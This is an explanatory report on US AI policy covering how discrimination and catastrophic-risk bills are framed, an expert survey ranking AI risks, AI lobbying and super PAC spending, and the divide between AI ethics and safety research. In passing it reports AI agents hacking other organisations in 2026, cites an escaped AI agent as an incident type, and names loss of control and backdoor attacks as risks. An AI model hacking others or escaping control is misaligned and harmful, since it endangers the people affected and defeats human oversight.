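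Because AI was new and touched many subjects, advocates could often choose which policy subject to present it under. Jacobson and colleagues call this "subsystem shopping". It resembles searching for a friendly policy venue, except that advocates choose a bill's subject as well as the institution that handles it. Supporters of Colorado's facial recognition bill combined policing with education, which made the bill harder to treat as just another crime bill. In Idaho, the Republican sponsor presented his bill as a response to the government's growing reliance on technology. He also had help from the American Bail Coalition, a trade group for bail insurers, whose members stood to lose business if courts used software to release more defendants without bail.

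The Idaho bill won a unanimous vote only after legislators removed its original requirement for proof that the software was free from bias. The resulting law lets people look for discrimination but doesn't oblige anyone to prevent it. Jacobson and colleagues suspect that such agreements can be a "pseudo-consensus". Democrats may accept a weak law as a first step, while Republicans may support it because it heads off a stronger one.

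Colorado followed a similar course in 2026, when Republicans co-sponsored the weaker replacement for its discrimination law. Frontier safety has met less partisan resistance in Congress, where members can treat it as a question of hacking or competition with China. The study can't show that the triggers caused any of this. It covers only laws that passed, not bills that failed because of partisan conflict, and the laws it covers differed in many ways at once.

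### How 272 experts ranked the risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts in 37 countries to assess 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025. For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). These were the five most severe risks if governments and companies took no additional measures:

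| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competition that leads developers to release unsafe systems | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

Discrimination isn't among them. Experts put the chance of catastrophe from AI that pursues its own goals, the category closest to loss of control, at about 17%. The estimate is 9% if governments and companies make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

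All the experts also chose up to three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, followed by concentration of power, mass disinformation, the loss of a shared sense of reality, and dangerous capabilities. Discrimination wasn't in this top five either. Even the leading choice was far from a consensus, though it was above the 12.5% each risk would have received if everyone had picked three at random.

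"Catastrophic" is defined unusually broadly here, covering more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, as well as "systemic oppression at global scale". The experts gave each of the 24 risks, including discrimination, at least a 5% chance of reaching this level even with cost-effective countermeasures. One of them thought it would be hard to keep the cost of AI discrimination below $20 billion a year, even with such measures. At that rate, losses would reach $100 billion in five years, so discrimination could become catastrophic by this definition through many small losses rather than one disaster.

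The severity scores also hide large differences in expected loss, because each step up the scale can represent a hundredfold increase in harm or more. A guaranteed loss of $50 million scores 3. A risk with a 25% chance of costing $100 billion and a 75% chance of costing $500,000 scores only 2.75 (0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 2), though its expected loss is about 500 times as high. For the same reason, a risk can score highly with no chance of catastrophe. One expert gave discrimination a 70% chance of substantial harm and a 30% chance of severe harm, for a score of 3.3, not far below the top score of 3.49.

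The panel may have been more worried than experts in general, because only 20% of the people the researchers invited directly took part, and others put themselves forward. The 100 experts who claimed knowledge of discrimination were not the same group as the 84 who claimed knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks, so some differences in severity may reflect who answered. Professional forecasters tend to give much lower probabilities than specialists. In forecasting tournaments with stricter definitions of catastrophe, estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%.

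The experts held governments and regulators highly responsible for nearly all of the risks, whatever their ranking. Respondents included staff from the British and South Korean AI safety institutes, so some were in effect rating the importance of their own work. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* also summarises the survey.

### How the rankings compare

| Group | When asked | More concerned about | Less concerned about |
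|---|---|---|---|
| American and British public | 2024 | Immediate harms, including bias and job losses | Existential harm |
| State legislators | 2021–22 | "Social and ethical risks", in both parties | Loss of control not tested |
| AI experts | 2025 | Dangerous capabilities, weapons, concentration of power | Discrimination, outside the top five |

Wiener's theory predicts that experts will worry about rare catastrophes more than the public does. The first and last rows fit this prediction, but only loosely, because Hoes and Gilardi grouped bias with misinformation and job losses, while the experts rated each separately. The experts ranked false information among the five most severe risks, so they and the public may largely agree about it. All three surveys were done before AI agents hacked other organisations in the summer of 2026, and the public may now find loss of control easier to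 imagine.

The experts' ranking of AI risks resembles that of US federal documents, which mention dangerous capabilities more often than discrimination. State committee reports are closer to the public's ranking. But the experts considered health care highly vulnerable to discrimination, while Hung and colleagues found that federal AI documents discuss health care comparatively little.

Party differences among voters don't always match those among legislators. Jacobson and colleagues cite a 2019 survey in which Democrats were more supportive of developing AI, but party made no significant difference to how important people thought it was to govern it. More recent polls show a growing partisan divide over AI governance. Democratic voters say they are more willing than Republican voters to accept police use of AI for purposes such as predicting crime, but Democratic legislators were far more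 likely than Republican legislators to think the risks of police AI outweighed its benefits. Legislators who vote with their party on police AI may therefore be voting against the views of their party's voters.

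## Lobbying, funding and the two expert communities

Civil rights groups, unions and digital rights groups also press governments to act on AI discrimination. In September 2023 the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, an American coalition, and its education fund opened a centre for research and advocacy on technology. In *Our Tech, Our Future*, a collection of essays for the centre, Akinwumi, Burrows and colleagues set out what they want from companies. Burrows, for example, asks employers to test AI tools on their own data, monitor the effects and give workers a say.

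The pressure on catastrophic risk comes from groups such as the Center for AI Safety, from philanthropic funders and from some developers, especially Anthropic. Government institutes don't lobby, but their advice can have a similar effect, as when Burnham relied on the AI Security Institute.

### Grants, fellowships and lobbying

Grants are hard to compare because few funders classify them by the type of harm they address. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gave about $46 million for AI safety in 2023. That November, ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, pledged more than $200 million for AI work in the public interest, but the pledge covered democracy, workers' rights and international rules as well as discrimination.

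Fellowships put experts into government offices. In 2022 Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for what became the first group of Horizon fellows, who worked on technology policy in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Although the sum is small by Washington's standards, a fellow may brief a legislator every week.

Companies have to report their federal lobbying, so the figures are better. Issue One, a group that campaigns on money in politics, compiled these for April to June 2026:

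| Company | Federal lobbying |
|---|---|
| Meta | Nearly $6 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | About $3 million |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million |

Anthropic's record spending was only about a tenth of the total. These figures also include lobbying on subjects other than AI, such as child safety and taxes. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* puts lobbyists' income from AI-related work at almost $130 million for 2025, but doesn't separate work on discrimination from work on catastrophic risk.

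American charities can't match these sums. Those that choose the tax code's standard spending test can spend no more than $1 million a year on lobbying. Much civil rights advocacy therefore takes the form of reports, lawsuits and public comments, which don't appear in lobbying records.

### The 2026 campaigns

*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in the 2026 cycle. Super PACs can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Most of the money came from two networks. The spending figures below are from Citation Needed's online tracker pages *Leading the Future* and *Public First*.

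| Network | Aim | Largest known donors | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light national rules that override state laws | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($50 million together); OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife ($25 million) | $37.6 million on 50 races |
| Public First | Stronger safeguards | Anthropic ($20 million) | $23.3 million on 14 races by 22 October |

Neither network campaigns mainly on discrimination, but both affect policy on it. A national law that overrode stricter state rules could displace Colorado's and Illinois's discrimination laws. WYSU (2026) reports that Anthropic said it was giving to a group that "opposes federal efforts to freeze state progress without adequate federal safeguards". Money given mainly to prevent catastrophe may therefore also help protect state discrimination laws.

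One smaller super PAC combines the two causes. Guardrails Alliance, formed in June 2026, has backing from union members, AI safety researchers and progressives, according to Arizona Capitol Times (2026). It supports AI safety rules and workers' rights. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that it had less than $400,000 in cash.

Public First's nonprofit parent said in June that it had raised $80 million, including $20 million from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). The nonprofit doesn't have to name the other donors, so the public can't identify all of them.

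The campaigns had little visible effect. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, in a Democratic primary for Congress, while Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future had also come to support the weaker version of the RAISE Act that Governor Hochul signed.

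A high win rate wouldn't prove much either, because it can come from backing favourites. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that the cryptocurrency industry's main network won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Its overall win rate was 91%, but its rate in the competitive races was about what chance would produce.

Many of the ads appealed to party loyalty. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 campaigns. One praised a Utah Democrat who had "fought back against MAGA", and another promoted a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Victories won with such ads are weak evidence of what voters think about AI.

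### Access and influence

Lobbying disclosures list the subjects a company raised and the bodies it contacted. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) could therefore report that Anthropic had lobbied both chambers of Congress and the White House on subjects including export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards. But companies don't have to disclose which side they took, what they said or how much they spent on each subject.

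Such records can prove access, but proving influence would require showing that an official would otherwise have acted differently. Companies also lobby more when they feel threatened, so heavy spending can accompany a strict bill without affecting it. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* reports a spike in the third quarter of 2026, when the industry faced criticism from both parties and the prospect of more regulation.

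Donations are just as ambiguous. Leading the Future funded a group that supported Byron Donalds, a Republican candidate for governor of Florida, while Public First ran ads praising his apparent opposition to federal preemption. One of the two networks could therefore claim credit for whatever position he took on a state AI law.

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in political donations from AI companies and a few of their leaders and investors, and argues that such money affects what officials do once elected. Donations could have this effect even if the donors' candidates lose, because legislators may avoid proposing bills that would attract a rich opponent, and there would be no record of the bills they didn't propose.

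Changes to a bill's text are better evidence of influence. In July 2024 Anthropic asked for amendments to California's SB 1047. In August the bill's sponsor dropped a planned state agency and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred, as Anthropic had suggested. Given the close match, Anthropic probably had some influence, although others had raised similar objections.

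### Do warnings about catastrophe help companies avoid regulation?

Critics have long suspected that AI companies talk about distant dangers to avoid regulation of present ones. The companies' positions only partly fit this charge:

| Company | Public view of catastrophic risk | SB 1047 (2024) | EU Code of Practice (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive signed the 2023 extinction statement | Asked for changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Signed |
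| OpenAI | Chief executive signed the statement | Opposed | Signed |
| Google | Head of Google DeepMind signed the statement | Opposed | Signed |
| Meta | Senior executive warned against speculation | Opposed | Refused to sign |
| xAI | Its founder, Elon Musk, has warned of extinction for years | Musk supported it | Signed only the safety chapter |

Anthropic, which warned about extinction, was among the companies most willing to accept new rules, and Meta, which played down extinction, was the least willing. If companies gave such warnings mainly to escape regulation, those that warned most should have fought hardest against new rules. Anthropic also endorsed SB 53 in 2025, before it passed, while OpenAI asked Governor Newsom to let companies comply by following federal or European rules.

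OpenAI fits the charge better. In 2022 it told EU officials that its model GPT-3 was not in itself high-risk, a classification that would have required checks for bias. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate to license powerful models. About a week later he said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, though he soon backed down. He then signed the extinction statement. OpenAI was calling for regulation of future models while resisting some rules on existing ones. But it also opposed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risk, so it wasn't simply accepting one kind of regulation to avoid the other.

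xAI is the best match. It accepted the Code's safety chapter, which makes considering discrimination optional, and then sued to block Colorado's discrimination law. But Musk had warned about AI for years before he founded the company, so his warnings can't have begun as a way to protect it.

Critics also accuse large developers of wanting safety rules because small competitors can't afford them. Compliance costs of $2 million would take 40% of revenue at a company with $5 million in sales, but only 0.01% at one with $20 billion. SB 53 would be a poor way to burden small competitors, since its main duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million. Anthropic's support for export controls on advanced chips is a more plausible example of commercial self-interest. The controls hold back its Chinese rivals, but they also fit its stated security concerns, so its support doesn't show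 which motive matters more.

### Did ordinary businesses defeat the discrimination laws?

Ordinary businesses may have mattered more to the failure of broad discrimination laws than technology companies, which civil rights advocates often blame. When Governor Youngkin vetoed Virginia's version of the Colorado law, he cited the burden on small firms and start-ups. Legislators can also dismiss a complaint from a distant AI company more easily than one from a local bank.

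But the number of businesses can't be the whole explanation, because Illinois's ban on discriminatory AI in employment has survived even though it applies to employers with a single worker. Complying with it takes much less work than Colorado's 2024 law would have required, so the amount of work for each business seems to matter at least as much as the number of businesses.

The two groups of opponents are also hard to separate. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which objected to Colorado's draft rules, represents both technology companies and ordinary employers. It spent roughly $70 million on federal lobbying in 2023, far more than any AI developer spent, but that total covers every subject it lobbied on, from taxes to trade.

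### Two research communities

The experts who advise officials on AI discrimination mostly work separately from those who advise them on catastrophic AI risk. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,775 papers on AI ethics with 1,780 on AI safety. The ethics papers came from the field's two main conferences. AI safety has no equivalent peer-reviewed conference, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh extended an existing collection with work from 35 laboratories and researchers, including preprints.

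One study compared the vocabulary of AI ethics and AI safety papers and sorted the papers by risk and remedy, using titles and abstracts. Words about racial disparity, injustice and facial recognition appeared only in the ethics papers. Words about catastrophic risk and backdoor attacks, in which someone hides a harmful behaviour in a model, appeared only in the safety papers. Both fields dealt with opaque models, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and misuse.

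A language model then read the full texts and scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how directly it engaged with the other field and on how far it combined the two fields' concerns. The 95.4% of papers that scored low on both were classed as "disengagement". The other 163 comprised 72 that placed the two fields' concerns side by side, 59 that tried to connect them in depth and 32 that attacked the other field's position. Such attacks were more than four times as common among ethics papers (1.48%) as among safety papers (0.34%).

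The 95.4% is evidence of separation, not hostility. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the other side, but their scores don't measure intent. Hiring bias, for example, isn't particularly relevant to a paper on how a robot copes with faulty sensors. The researchers also excluded "sociotechnical AI safety", which tries to bring social science into safety research, and this may have made the fields look further apart. The classification is uncertain too, because the researchers' scores at first agreed only moderately with the model's. Agreement rose after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their scores, so the improvement doesn't independently confirm the classification.

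The two expert communities offer officials different remedies even when they share a concern, such as opaque AI. Ethics researchers often want explanations that a rejected applicant can use, while safety researchers more often want to inspect a model's internal workings and control its behaviour. An official who knows people in only one community may never hear about the other's remedy.

The same gap exists outside research. In March 2026 Stanford Law School brought AI researchers and technology companies together with civil rights lawyers, nonprofit leaders and law professors. The organisers' essay, summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Banks et al. on Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World* (2026), describes them as two groups that "rarely engage with each other".

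### Agreement without shared reasons

*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) proposed that people worried about near-term risks and people worried about long-term risks should support the same policies for different reasons. The paper calls this an "incompletely theorized agreement", a term from constitutional law. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is an example, since its drafters agreed on a list of rights without agreeing on why people have them.

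Stix and Maas recommend such agreements when a practical problem is urgent and the underlying dispute is unlikely to end soon. The dispute over extinction seems unlikely to end soon. In *Why They Disagree* (2026), Koçak, Puranam and Truong analysed the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast and found that optimists and pessimists about existential risk differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect, which more facts about today's AI may not settle.

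Stix and Maas suggested cooperation on research norms, military AI, disinformation and protection from manipulation. They also warned that an agreement can collapse when circumstances change, cut short a debate that might have led to a better policy, or be too vague to require anything. Three policies they didn't discuss are a good test of such cooperation.

Audits have support in both communities, but the word covers very different work. An auditor of hiring software compares selection rates, while an auditor of a frontier model may test whether it can help someone make a weapon. A law that required only "independent audits" would be vague in the way Stix and Maas feared. The two sides could still agree on who may audit, what access auditors get and who pays them.

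Incident reporting works for both harms when something visibly goes wrong, such as a wrongful arrest or an escaped AI agent. The EU's definition of a serious incident covers breaches of fundamental rights as well as physical harm. But most hiring discrimination consists of rejections that look ordinary, so civil rights groups would also need regular reporting of selection rates.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that, among papers that tried to connect AI safety and AI ethics, 13 of the 38 from safety discussed public oversight, which includes audits and incident reporting, compared with one of the 21 from ethics. These numbers are small, and ethics researchers have written a great deal about bias audits elsewhere.

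**Whistleblower protection** fits best because the same rule can protect an engineer who reports a hidden bias and one who reports a dangerous capability. SB 53's protections are mostly limited to catastrophic risk, but a bipartisan Senate bill from May 2025 would cover reports of any violation of federal law in the development or use of AI, and of serious dangers to public safety. Current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked companies for similar protection in a June 2024 open letter. The letter listed risks ranging from "the further entrenchment of existing inequalities" to human extinction, without requiring signatories to rank them.
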